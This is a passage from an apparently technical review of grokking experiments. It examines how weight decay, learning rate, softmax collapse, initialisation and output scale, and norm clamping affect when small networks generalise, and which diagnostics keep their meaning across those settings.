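At λ = 2 the formula predicts a delay of about zero, because the squared norm is 599 at memorisation and 602 afterwards. Yet the three runs that grokked took over 40,000 steps on average. The paper gives no memorisation time for these runs. If they fitted their data early and generalised much later, the predicted delay is wrong, and so is the claim that a delay requires a fall in norm. If they fitted their data only just before they generalised, there was little delay, but then the formula doesn't predict when grokking happens. Either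 way, these runs would be good for recording a Fourier diagnostic, since the norm hardly changes between the two points.

The failures at small λ are less informative because the runs may have been too short for a norm gap to open. Truong and colleagues stopped them after 15,000 steps and concluded that there was no norm gap to drive grokking. But the delay seen at λ = 0.1 would scale up to about 120,000 steps at λ = 0.01. Over 15,000 steps at that λ, decay alone would have lowered the squared norm by only 26%, and the actual drop was 19%.

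### The learning rate and the norm ratio

The formula depends on η and λ only through their product, but the measured grokking time depends heavily on which of them is changed. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, grokking took 12,700 steps. With the same product but η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, it took 100,350 steps in the four of five runs that grokked. Over the full sweep of learning rates at λ = 1, Truong and colleagues cut η by a factor of 20, and grokking time rose by a factor of about 120.

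They report $R^2 = 0.92$ for a linear fit of grokking time against 1/η, but the fit predicts that grokking at η = 0.002 happens about 5,400 steps before training starts. On a grid that varied both η and λ, the product of grokking time, η and λ had a standard deviation about 2.7 times its mean, which is poor support for calling ηλ universal.

One possible explanation follows from the rough calculation above. AdamW's step length is proportional to η, so the squared norm settles at a value proportional to η/λ. Lowering η at λ = 1 would bring the norm down towards the very low values at which the λ = 2 runs had trouble. Nobody seems to have checked this on these runs, but the possibility is a reason to sweep λ at fixed η rather than treat the two as interchangeable.

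The best evidence for the norm ratio comes from 49 runs at seven primes, all with λ = 1, in which the predicted and measured delays have a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation arises because the time at which memorisation ends affects both delays. From $p = 53$ to $p = 127$, memorisation ends 836 steps later, which directly shortens the measured delay. The later end also gives weight decay more time to shrink the weights before the first norm is measured, which lowers the predicted delay. The grokking time falls by only 665 steps over the same range.

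The formula predicts the delay even less well at a single setting. In 60 runs with $p = 97$, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, its average error was 34.6%, and it overestimated the delay in 57 of them. The delays varied by about 19% around their mean, so guessing the mean every time would give an error of around 15%.

The delay still scales roughly as 1/λ in the range where every run groks. This makes $\eta\lambda t$, the cumulative amount of decay after $t$ steps, a useful third axis for plotting a diagnostic at fixed η. If runs line up on that axis but not against the norm, the diagnostic tracks cumulative decay rather than the norm.

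### Thresholds depend on the budget

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, tests a wider range of λ and finds memorisation without generalisation at low values, grokking at intermediate values and collapse at λ = 10. Most of the runs use a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads, trained on half the table modulo 97 at the same learning rate as Truong and colleagues' main sweep. From a fit to 210 runs, Verma estimates that the boundary between memorisation and grokking is at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% interval of 0.0109 to 0.0200.

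This number describes a network and a training length together. Verma matched the training length across the runs in the fit, and if the delay goes as 1/λ, training ten times as long should move the boundary down by about a factor of ten. The same procedure gives 0.0511 for a multilayer perceptron, 0.0365 for an LSTM and 0.0144 for Mamba, two architectures that process sequences without attention. (The abstract calls this range roughly an order of magnitude, but it is a factor of 3.5.)

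Above the boundary, Verma's grokking time falls from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2. The fitted exponent is 0.757, whereas pure decay would give 1. Truong and colleagues' grokking times give a similar exponent of 0.78 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but their delays, which exclude memorisation time, give 1.09. If Verma also counts from the start of training, memorisation time may explain much of the gap between 0.757 and 1.

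The upper limit carries over even less well from one network to another. Verma's four-layer network grokked fastest at λ = 2, in about 830 steps judging by its batch size, while seven of Truong and colleagues' ten one-layer networks never grokked at that value. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics*, a two-layer network 128 units wide reached 99.7% test accuracy at λ = 2, but a one-layer network 64 units wide reached 17%. A sweep should therefore locate both limits for the network being studied before anyone interprets a diagnostic near either of them.

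### Why learning can stall at λ = 0

A network that fails to generalise without decay looks like evidence that decay builds the circuit. Prieto and colleagues show that the cause can be rounding error. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all of them. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about $10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the right logit leads every other logit by about 16, the computer therefore evaluates

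$$\sum_k e^{z_k} = e^{z_y},$$

where $y$ is the right answer. The loss on that example becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the right answer's logit. They call this softmax collapse. In 64-bit arithmetic the lead has to reach about 36.

Networks reach such leads because, after memorisation, scaling up the logits is the easy way to lower the loss. In networks with and without bias terms, Prieto and colleagues found that updates soon lined up with the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. An update in that direction makes the network more confident without changing its answers.

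They tested the explanation on a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training pairs, the network began to generalise but stopped when softmax collapse set in, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With fewer pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved. Manually setting the gradients for the right answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is good evidence that collapse helps cause the stall by removing those gradients.

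Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the right logit is $x$ and a wrong one is $-x$. With the ordinary softmax, the right logit's term is $e^{16}$ times the wrong one's at $x = 8$. With StableMax, the ratio gets that large only at about $x = 3{,}000$. Using StableMax and no weight decay, the network grokked on three common tasks. One was modular addition trained on 40% of the pairs, where the network had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax. The weight norm rose substantially in the StableMax runs.

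Those runs show that grokking does not require a falling norm, but they do not show that the ordinary loss would reach the same solution with unlimited precision, because StableMax changes the loss as well as the arithmetic. A careful sweep would use StableMax at every λ, or at least compute the ordinary softmax in 64 bits, and would record the share of training examples with exactly zero loss.

Their second remedy keeps the ordinary loss and removes the part of the gradient $g$ that points along the weights:

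$$g_\perp = g - \frac{w \cdot g}{w \cdot w}\,w .$$

A transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and every step perpendicular to the weights reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, with no separate period of memorisation. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step adds $\eta^2\|g_\perp\|^2$ to the squared norm, so the norm can't shrink. If a Fourier diagnostic rises in such a run, shrinking weights can't be the cause. Any study that already has the code for the diagnostic could add this run with little extra work.

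Prieto and colleagues conclude that decay mainly stops the logits from growing without limit and prevents the rounding errors. This also offers an explanation for the delay with ordinary decay. At first, larger logits reduce the loss by more than the larger norm adds to the penalty, and the other directions dominate the update only once these two effects balance. They attribute the known cases of grokking without decay under squared error to a similar limit on logit growth, since larger logits overshoot the target and no longer reduce the loss. But in their own tests, networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise under squared error, so unlimited logit growth can't be the only obstacle.

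### Does decay make the spectrum sparse?

Prieto and colleagues also find that networks that grok at λ = 0 have Fourier sparsity similar to that of networks that grok with weight decay. They rightly call this evidence superficial, since two networks can have equally sparse weights but use their frequencies differently. Ablating the key frequencies in both kinds of network would be more convincing.

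The result is still hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' view that weight decay prunes unused frequencies, and with the threshold role that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives to decay. If decay did the pruning in every network, a network trained without decay should keep its unused frequencies.

A network trained without weight decay can keep its non-key frequencies and still look sparse. In the earlier example of an embedding with five key frequencies, decay weakened the other 51 until the Gini coefficient reached 0.57, and the norm fell from 4.2 to about 2.3. If there is no decay and the other 51 stay at 0.5, the network can reach the same coefficient without pruning anything, but the key frequencies have to grow from 1 to about 9.9, which raises the norm to 22.

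So the pruning claim and the λ = 0 result are compatible. If weight decay does the pruning, the strength of the non-key frequencies should fall faster at larger λ and stay roughly level at λ = 0. A fall at λ = 0 would mean the gradient prunes too. Showing a threshold in λ would take runs with small λ, a long training budget and a numerically stable loss, because a short budget and softmax collapse can each produce an apparent threshold.

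Weight decay is only one of many penalties that can lead to grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) reports grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the ordinary weight norm often grows while the network generalises. Like the StableMax runs, these results are counterexamples to the claim that a falling norm causes grokking.

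Swapping penalties can introduce a new confound, however. A low-rank penalty directly lowers the effective rank of the weights, so effective rank becomes a poor measure of whether a circuit has formed. The comparison run should use a penalty that acts on something the diagnostic doesn't measure. For example, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights is a fairer test of a Fourier diagnostic than of a count of near-zero weights, because it pushes weights toward zero but doesn't specifically favour cosines, which have few entries near zero.

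### Late loss of generalisation

Most sweeps stop soon after test accuracy rises. Training for longer provides a second check, because a diagnostic that tracks generalisation should also respond if the network later stops generalising.

Prakash and Martin varied weight decay in an MNIST network. Without decay, test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and later fell to about 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the late decline was very slight. At their learning rate of 0.0005, decay alone takes 200,000 steps to shrink a weight to 37% of its size, so it has little effect during memorisation but a large effect over the full run of ten million steps.

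They recommend two measures computed from the eigenvalues of each layer's correlation matrix, which is the product of the layer's weight matrix with its transpose, divided by the number of rows. One is the exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues. The other is the number of "correlation traps", which they find by shuffling the entries of the weight matrix, recomputing the eigenvalues, and counting those far outside the range expected for a random matrix. Multiplying all weights by a constant changes neither measure, so overall growth of the norm alone can't produce the result.

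Without weight decay, the exponent averaged 4.0 before generalisation, 2.9 at the peak and 1.1 after the collapse. In their theory, generalisation is best at an exponent of 2. They describe the average at the peak as close to 2, but the reported value is 2.9. The number of traps rose from zero at the peak to an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second.

The trap count doesn't match the loss of accuracy as well in the run with decay, which ended with two traps in the first layer and one in the second but lost hardly any accuracy. The run without decay also had one trap in the second layer, and its accuracy collapsed. A shuffled matrix has outlying eigenvalues when a few entries are very large or the entries have a large mean, and decay restrains both. The count may therefore partly reflect how freely the weights could grow. Prakash and Martin's stronger evidence is that the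 leading direction in the first layer comes to resemble a particular digit, which is at least a specific account of what goes wrong.

Networks trained with weight decay can still lose accuracy late in training. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four values of λ. All five kept their accuracy at λ = 0.1, but one lost it at λ = 0.5, two at λ = 1 and one at λ = 2. Five runs per value are too few to show a trend, but these losses are a reason not to treat a diagnostic's last recorded value as its final one.

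### Which diagnostics keep their meaning?

In a sweep over weight decay λ, the weight norm can seem to predict grokking very well because it depends on how much decay each run had. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics*, the total norm separated grokking from non-grokking runs with a score of 0.98 on a pool of 22 runs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The norm could do this just by reflecting λ, without containing any information about the circuit. Scoring the runs separately within each λ would test this, but it requires some values of λ at which only some of the seeds grok in time.

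The paper's own diagnostic scored 0.41 on the same pool. It tracks the probabilities that the network gives to the right answers, fits a linear rule to how their distribution changes over a few hundred steps, and measures how badly the rule fits. A poor fit is meant to mark a transition. But the peak was highest at λ = 0 (0.78), where no run grokked within the 6,000 steps, and lower at λ = 1 (0.68) and λ = 2 (0.61). A single cutoff for all λ would therefore pick out the wrong runs. The paper's alarm instead compares each run with its own baseline, and it performs much better on a different set of runs.

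It also includes a control at λ = 1 meant to show that the diagnostic is more than a proxy for the norm. Adding noise to the weights disturbed the network about three times as much in windows where the linear rule fitted badly. When the researchers sorted the same noise experiments by norm, high-norm windows were less fragile, and they take this reversal as evidence that the diagnostic differs from the norm. But they also note that the diagnostic and the norm move in opposite directions over time in these runs. A perfect proxy for a *low* norm would give the same reversal, so the control doesn't establish whether the diagnostic is more than a proxy.

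Measures of attention can also change their meaning. In Verma, the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of different heads rises from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking and later falls to 0.88 while accuracy holds. At λ = 10 the similarity is 1, but the network has collapsed. Decay alone could produce this, since heads with very small weights all spread their attention evenly. High similarity is therefore ambiguous unless one also checks the size of the attention scores or the network's accuracy.

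The Fourier measures are more reliable when λ varies, with some conditions. Two runs at different λ can have the same Gini coefficient even if one reached it through growth and the other through pruning. Restricted and excluded loss need to be used in their accuracy versions. Test accuracy with only the key frequencies kept has the same meaning at every λ, but the key frequencies have to be identified separately in each run because changing λ may change which ones the network uses.

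Truong and colleagues tracked a Fourier measure, the share of energy outside the main frequencies, but only at λ = 1. It fell from 0.12 before grokking to 0.002 afterwards in five runs. Recording it across their whole sweep, with a λ = 0 arm and a stable loss, would show whether a given share corresponds to the same test accuracy when the norm is falling, level or rising.

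## Varying the scale of the initial weights and of the output

Weight decay changes the norm gradually. An experimenter can also change it before training starts by multiplying the random starting weights by a factor $\sigma$, the initialisation scale. The output scale $\alpha$ multiplies the network's outputs without changing the starting norm. Both can make training lazier, and papers on grokking often treat them as one control. *Position* (2025), for instance, lists both smaller starting weights and smaller outputs as ways to remove the delay. The two affect a diagnostic very differently, because only $\sigma$ changes the starting weights it is computed from.

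### What each factor does in a two-layer network

A network with one ReLU neuron, input weight $w$, output weight $v$ and an input of 1 has output $vw$. Both weights start at 1.

| | Standard start | Starting weights doubled ($\sigma = 2$) | Outputs multiplied by 4 ($\alpha = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Output | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Length of the output's gradient | 1.41 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
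| Relative weight change that moves the output by 0.4 | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The last row is a simple measure of laziness. The two altered networks are equally lazy, but only one has a larger norm. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) gives the general rule that, in a network homogeneous of degree $q$ in its weights, scaling the starting weights by $c$ is equivalent to scaling the output by $c^q$. With two layers, laziness therefore depends on $\sigma^2\alpha$. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found this dependence in a two-layer network on a regression task, where $\sigma^2\alpha$ controlled both the relative change in the weights and the final test loss.

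Both factors also enlarge the random output that the network gives before any training. To avoid this, Kumar and colleagues subtract the starting output and train

$$\tilde f(x, w) = \alpha\,[\,f(x, w) - f(x, w_0)\,],$$

where $w_0$ stands for the starting weights. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that this subtraction drastically improves performance at large $\alpha$.

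The subtraction has two side effects that matter when measuring Fourier structure. The starting weights still contribute to the embedding's spectrum, even though their initial effect on the output is subtracted. Weight decay also pulls the output towards $-\alpha f(x, w_0)$ instead of zero. A cleaner way to start a two-layer network from zero output is to pair the hidden neurons, with the same input weights and opposite output weights within each pair.

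### Producing and removing grokking

Liu and colleagues used large starting weights and small training sets to produce grokking on ordinary tasks. On 1,000 film reviews, a recurrent network with $\sigma = 6$ and $\lambda = 1$ fitted its training data within 100 steps but only began to generalise at around step 1,000. The comparison run had standard starting weights and no weight decay, so it changed two things at once. Their experiment with molecules isolates the effect of the starting scale better, because neither run used weight decay. Test loss dropped late at $\sigma = 3$ but not at the standard scale.

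They also nearly removed grokking from a transformer learning addition modulo 113 by starting the weights at 0.8 times the standard norm and holding the norm there. That run doesn't show the effect of a smaller initial norm alone, and a low initial norm doesn't last once the norm can change during training.

The effect of the initialisation scale $\sigma$ is hard to see in finished networks. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, the delay grew almost linearly with $\sigma$, but the final embedding values clustered around ±0.4 at every scale. Diagnostics of the embedding's size and of its structure could therefore each give similar values across the finished networks. Comparing the networks is more useful during the delay, when their norms still differ.

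Kumar and colleagues varied the output scale instead. They first trained a network of 100 hidden neurons on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent on squared error. The network grokked while its norm rose, which showed that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm. They then varied the output scale $\alpha$, which could lengthen the delay or remove it.

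Their main example is a regression task with a quadratic target, $\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$. The network averages $N$ neurons, each of which applies $h + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$ to its input. Larger $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and very large $\alpha$ gave poor final test loss. The norm rose here too, but this may have been unavoidable in this set-up. If the starting output is subtracted, as their appendix describes, the squared norm must grow by $N\|\beta\|^2/(\alpha\epsilon)$ for the network to fit the target exactly. The modular-arithmetic run is therefore a better counterexample to theories in which grokking requires a falling norm.

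Kumar and colleagues then kept the enlarged starting weights in Liu and colleagues' teacher–student and MNIST tasks and removed the delay by lowering $\alpha$ alone (to 0.0001 on MNIST). This is good evidence that a large starting norm isn't enough to cause grokking. They report the same trend in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, with the delay vanishing at $\alpha = 0.15$, but the optimiser complicates that result.

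### Output scale and the learning rate

Kumar and colleagues changed the learning rate along with the output scale, setting $\eta = \eta_0/\alpha^2$. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that this rule suits gradient descent on squared error but not AdamW with cross-entropy. Under AdamW, a factor of $\alpha$ in the gradient largely cancels, so dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ makes the steps smaller. In PyTorch, the smaller learning rate also weakens weight decay by the same factor.

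They tested this on the same transformer, with Nanda and colleagues' settings. With $\eta = \eta_0/\alpha^2$, a larger $\alpha$ delayed generalisation, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.001, a larger $\alpha$ instead made generalisation happen earlier. They attribute this to softmax temperature, since multiplying the logits by $\alpha$ makes the output probabilities sharper.

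*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives that a larger output scale speeds up grokking when the starting weights are small. It cites Kumar and colleagues as having reported the same effect, but they reported that a larger output scale slows grokking.

Singh and colleagues are right that the old rule changes too much under AdamW, but a fixed learning rate isn't the only fair alternative. They say the rule keeps the size of the weight updates constant, but Kumar and colleagues' stated reason for it was to keep the early change in the outputs constant. The table shows what happens in the first steps when $\alpha$ is four times as large, assuming the starting output is zero.

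| Optimiser and settings | Change in weights per step | Change in outputs per step | Decay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $\eta/16$ | ×1/4 | ×1 | ×1/16 |
| AdamW, $\eta/16$ | ×1/16 | ×1/4 | ×1/16 |
| AdamW, $\eta$ unchanged | ×1 | ×4 | ×1 |
| AdamW, $\eta/4$ and $4\lambda$ | ×1/4 | ×1 | ×1 |

The setup in the last row does with AdamW what Kumar and colleagues intended, and it also keeps the decay constant. Neither paper reports such runs, so the effect of laziness alone in this transformer remains open.

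The confound also affects the interpretation of a small crossed experiment in Kumar and colleagues' appendix. Their transformer had a long delay at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back. They conclude that extra laziness compensates for extra decay. But if the learning rate in these runs followed the $\eta_0/\alpha^2$ rule, the decay rate $\eta\lambda$ was $4\eta_0$, $20\eta_0$ and $2.6\eta_0$, respectively. The delay disappeared only in the run with the fastest decay, so the decay rate alone could explain all three results.

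Singh and colleagues doubt that their transformer was ever lazy, because the effective rank of its final features changed throughout training, including before it generalised. Kumar and colleagues had also noticed that the transformer's loss soon departed from that of its linear approximation. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* finds that the neural tangent kernel, which stays constant in lazy training, changes well before test accuracy rises. A diagnostic that measures distance from the starting features could therefore rise early without indicating when the network will generalise.

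The size of a network's activations can also be part of how it memorises. Singh and colleagues recomputed a transformer's training loss after dividing each input vector to the hidden layer by its norm. This loss was far higher than the ordinary training loss while the network was memorising, and fell as it generalised. The memorised solution therefore depended partly on the size of these vectors, which a diagnostic based only on their directions would miss.

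### Same features, different encodings

The experiments described so far measure when a network generalises. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compare what networks have learned by the end of training. They varied only $\sigma$ and kept the data, architecture and regularisation fixed. They call a run grokking if the time between fitting the training data and generalising is longer than the time it took to fit, and steady learning otherwise.

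Their modular-addition network has 512 hidden ReLU neurons and learns from 70% of the table for $p = 113$, in batches of 64. Weight decay is very weak, at $\lambda = 3\times10^{-5}$, with a learning rate of 0.005. Grokking begins at about $\sigma = 0.4$. The delay is short by the standards of this field: one of their measures puts it between about epochs 20 and 47, or some 3,800 updates. (The main text gives ten seeds per setting for this task and five for their other one, but the appendix gives the numbers the other way round.)

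They compared features by computing the inverse participation ratio of each neuron's Fourier components. A neuron that splits its strength equally between the sine and cosine of one frequency scores 0.5. The average was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones, and they concluded that both kinds of network had learned the same Fourier features.

Similar averages show only that both kinds of network have neurons tuned to frequencies. Showing that the networks use the key frequencies in the same way would require ablating them, as it would for Prieto and colleagues' comparison of sparsity.

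The differences appeared when they pruned the networks. They set the smallest fraction $q$ of the weights in each layer to zero, measured test accuracy $A(q)$, and repeated this for every fraction. Compressibility is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 - \int_0^1 A(q)\,dq}.$$

A network that keeps perfect accuracy until it has lost 80% of its weights and then fails completely would have a compressibility score of 5. Compressibility hardly depended on $\sigma$ among grokked networks. In the steady runs, it increased as $\sigma$ fell, and the final training loss rose almost linearly with compressibility. Manning-Coe and colleagues call this the compressive regime. Compressibility was unrelated to test loss.

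Part of that trade-off may come from the size of the logits. All the modular-addition networks reached 100% accuracy, but smaller initial weights could leave a network with both sparser weights and smaller logits, and therefore a higher loss. Recording the size of the logits would show how much of the trade-off this explains.

Initialisation scale doesn't determine compressibility by itself. Raising the batch size from 64 to 200 eliminated the compressive regime, and the Fourier scores of grokked and steadily trained networks then no longer differed significantly.

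For diagnostics, the most useful result is that two kinds of sparsity moved in opposite directions. In the compressive regime, the more compressible networks had a higher Gini coefficient across their individual weights but a lower inverse participation ratio in the Fourier basis. There is a simple reason why this can happen. Suppose that a neuron has 113 output weights:

| Output weights | Gini coefficient of the weights | Fourier spectrum |
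|---|---|---|
| A cosine | 0.27 | All at one frequency |
| One nonzero weight | 0.99 | Equal strength at all 56 frequencies |

A clean Fourier feature uses nearly all its weights, so pushing many of them to zero makes the feature less clean. Weight sparsity and Fourier sparsity differ, so a paper that reports "sparsity" should specify which kind.

In the most extreme case, with ten times the weight decay ($\lambda = 3\times10^{-4}$), Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, which they describe as 25-fold compression. Their abstract gives this figure soon after claiming that the features are the same. But in these networks the average inverse participation ratio fell by nearly a factor of ten, and they write that the Fourier representation was breaking down. The claim that the features are the same is much better supported for the moderate runs.

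Even in the extreme runs, the Fourier circuit may still be present when individual neurons score low, because many neurons with a few nonzero weights each could add up to clean waves in the logits. Measuring the $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ terms in the logits and removing the key frequencies would distinguish a lost circuit from one that the network has encoded differently.

A sparsity or compression measure can therefore differ between networks that have learned the same features, even if it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights. Their pruning score ranks weights within each layer, so in a network without biases the overall scale doesn't affect it, but the initialisation scale still does. (If it ranked all weights together, it would also depend on the relative scales of the layers.) Such a measure can still be useful within one run, but a threshold found at one initialisation scale may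 not apply at another.

Compressibility can be misleading even within a run. In the modular-addition runs, it peaked soon after the network generalised, at 67% above its later level in the grokking case and 50% above in the steady case. It then fell while the neurons became more concentrated in the Fourier basis, so anyone using it as a progress measure would have missed that the Fourier features were still becoming cleaner.

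### A task with no visible progress

Manning-Coe and colleagues' second task uses the Ising model from physics, a grid of spins, each up or down, that tend to align with their neighbours at low temperature and become disordered at high temperature. They trained a convolutional network on 300 snapshots of a 16-by-16 grid to label each one ordered or disordered. The most useful clue is the energy, which rises with the number of neighbouring spins that point in opposite directions. The magnetisation, the sum of the spins, is less reliable here because the training set includes ordered snapshots with unusually low magnetisation.

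Most neurons in the last hidden layer correlated with the energy in both grokked and steadily trained networks. The grokked networks were noisier, and in three seeds many neurons correlated with magnetisation instead, so the two kinds of network learned only approximately the same features on this task. Compressibility had no clear relation to $\sigma$.

The two tasks differ most during the delay. In modular addition, the neurons became steadily more concentrated in the Fourier basis while test accuracy stayed flat. In the Ising network, correlations with the energy and magnetisation stayed roughly constant until the network generalised. Over the same period, the Ising network's weights moved almost straight towards zero, according to a measure that gives more influence to weights that affect the output more. The weights in modular addition moved towards zero much less directly.

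This makes the Ising network a useful control. During its delay the weights shrink but the known features don't improve, so a diagnostic that rises is probably responding to the shrinkage. The control isn't perfect, because the correlation could stay flat while the network improved its features in some other way or lost memorised ones.

### A crossed design

Varying one factor at a time can give an answer that holds only at the chosen values of the others. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a 12,000-parameter network on addition modulo 10. The network grokked in 20%, 27%, 90% and 0% of runs at $\lambda$ = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. (The paper gives ten seeds per value, which can't produce 27%, so there must have been more runs at $\lambda = 0.01$.) A test of initialisation scale at $\lambda = 1$ would have found no effect because no run generalised there.

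A workable grid has $\sigma$ at 1/2, 1 and 2, $\alpha$ at 1/4, 1 and 4, and three levels of weight decay, including zero. With ten seeds that makes 270 runs, which is feasible for networks this small. As in a sweep over $\lambda$, each seed uses the same training pairs and the same random draw in every run, with the draw multiplied by $\sigma$. The starting output should be zero.

The decay levels have to suit the optimiser. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found the fastest grokking at $\lambda = 5$ for a transformer with AdamW and at $\lambda = 0.001$ for a simpler network with plain gradient descent, a 5,000-fold difference. The two setups also used different learning rates, so the decay per step, $\eta\lambda$, differed by a factor of about 170.

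For AdamW and two layers, these settings keep the early change in outputs and the decay per step the same across $\sigma$ and $\alpha$:

$$\eta = \frac{\eta_0}{\sigma\alpha}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,\sigma\alpha .$$

In a ReLU network without biases, cells with the same $\sigma^2\alpha$ then make identical predictions at every step, apart from rounding and AdamW's small constant $\varepsilon$. For example, the cell with $\sigma = 2$ and $\alpha = 1/4$ matches the one with $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, but all its weights are twice as large throughout. The nine combinations of $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ therefore require only five runs, and rescaling their checkpoints can produce the other four. Attention breaks this equivalence, so a transformer needs all nine runs. Repeating the $\alpha$ comparison at a fixed learning rate would also be useful, since Singh and colleagues found that this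 choice reversed the trend.

In every cell, log the diagnostic, the norm of the layers it uses, and test accuracy with only the key frequencies kept. The patterns to look for are these:

| Comparison | Diagnostic follows features | Diagnostic follows size |
|---|---|---|
| Same predictions, different norm | Same curve | Curves differ throughout |
| Different $\alpha$, same $\sigma$ and decay | Moves earlier or later with the circuit | Moves with the norm, even when the circuit doesn't |
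| No decay, norm rising | Rises if the circuit forms | Moves in the opposite direction from runs with a falling norm |
| Norm falling, no circuit | Stays flat | Changes anyway |

The second row is the most informative for measures that don't depend on overall scale, such as the Gini coefficient, because they automatically pass the test in the first row. Restricted and excluded loss also pass that test, since the logits are identical there, but they can still depend on logit size.

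Some diagnostics will fit neither column. If two finished networks have the same norm and respond the same way to removing the key frequencies, but a diagnostic still differs with $\sigma$ or $\lambda$, that diagnostic probably measures how the network encodes its features. Compressibility in Manning-Coe and colleagues' steady runs is a likely example. Such a diagnostic needs a separate baseline for each combination of starting scale and decay.

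## Holding the weight norm fixed during training

Changing the weight decay or the starting scale still lets the norm drift during training, so the norm and the circuit change together. A norm clamp prevents this by rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step. If a clamped network generalises, a fall in norm was not necessary for it to do so, and a diagnostic that rises in that run can't be measuring a fall in norm.

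Liu and colleagues held the weight norm fixed at different values and plotted the final losses at each one. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a 2026 preprint from the group behind the delay formula, instead measures how long a network takes to grok at each fixed norm.

### The procedure

The main network learns addition modulo 59 from 40% of the table. It has an embedding, a hidden layer of 256 neurons and an output matrix, and trains with AdamW at $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$. The experiment goes like this:

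1. Train the network freely and record the total norm of its weight matrices when test accuracy first reaches 90%. Call this norm $W_c$.
2. Start again with the same seed and training pairs, and train normally until the network has fitted its training data.
3. From then on, multiply all the weight matrices by one common factor after every step, so that their total norm stays at $\rho W_c$.
4. Leave AdamW's running averages alone, because resetting them would be a second intervention.
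5. Include runs at $\rho = 1$, which undergo the same rescaling at the norm the network would have reached anyway.
6. Train until the slowest runs finish, which can take ten times as long as a free run.

The rescaling in step 3 is

$$w \leftarrow w\,\frac{\rho W_c}{\|w\|}.$$

Step 1 gives surprisingly stable values for the norm at grokking. The norm peaked near step 340, while the network was memorising, and the network grokked as the norm fell. At $p = 59$, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of training pairs went from 30% to 65%. At $\lambda = 3$, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, even though the grokking time changed sevenfold. Defining grokking as 80% or 95% test accuracy changed the norm at grokking by less than 2%.

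The apparent threshold changes with weight decay. The norm at grokking was about 49, 55 and 63 at $\lambda$ = 3, 1 and 0.3. If the addition circuit strictly required a particular norm, that norm shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay. More likely, the norm settles at a different level for each $\lambda$, and networks grok at around that level.

### Grokking at every held norm

The team ran 16 seeds at each of four held norms and four learning rates, for up to 30,000 steps. The table gives the median grokking time in steps.

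| Held norm | $\eta = 0.001$ | $\eta = 0.002$ | $\eta = 0.004$ | $\eta = 0.008$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 ($\rho = 0.85$) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 ($\rho = 1.00$) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 ($\rho = 1.15$) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 ($\rho = 1.30$) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at all four norms, so grokking doesn't require the norm to fall or to reach any particular value within this range. The norm still strongly affects how long grokking takes, since a network held at a norm 53% higher took 19 times as long. All 16 seeds finished in every cell except two at $\rho = 1.30$, where 12 to 14 did. The paper calls the medians for those two cells slight underestimates, which suggests that it left out the unfinished seeds, because a median over all 16 would not be an underestimate.

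The $\rho = 1$ networks are a control for any harm from the rescaling itself, and they grokked on roughly the same timescale as free ones. They also test the idea that the delay is the time the norm takes to fall. The clamp put them at $W_c$ soon after they had memorised their training data, so if that idea were right they should have grokked almost immediately, but they still took about 4,000 steps.

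The delay formula that Truong and colleagues derived for unclamped training has the same problem. Under a clamp, the ratio of norms in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is zero, but the measured delays run to tens of thousands of steps. The clamp study treats the two results as complementary, with the formula applying when the norm can fall and the clamp result applying when it is fixed. The study also says the clamp confirms that the norm is the variable that has to cross a threshold, but this is hard to reconcile with clamped networks grokking while their norm stays constant.

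### How far the exponential holds

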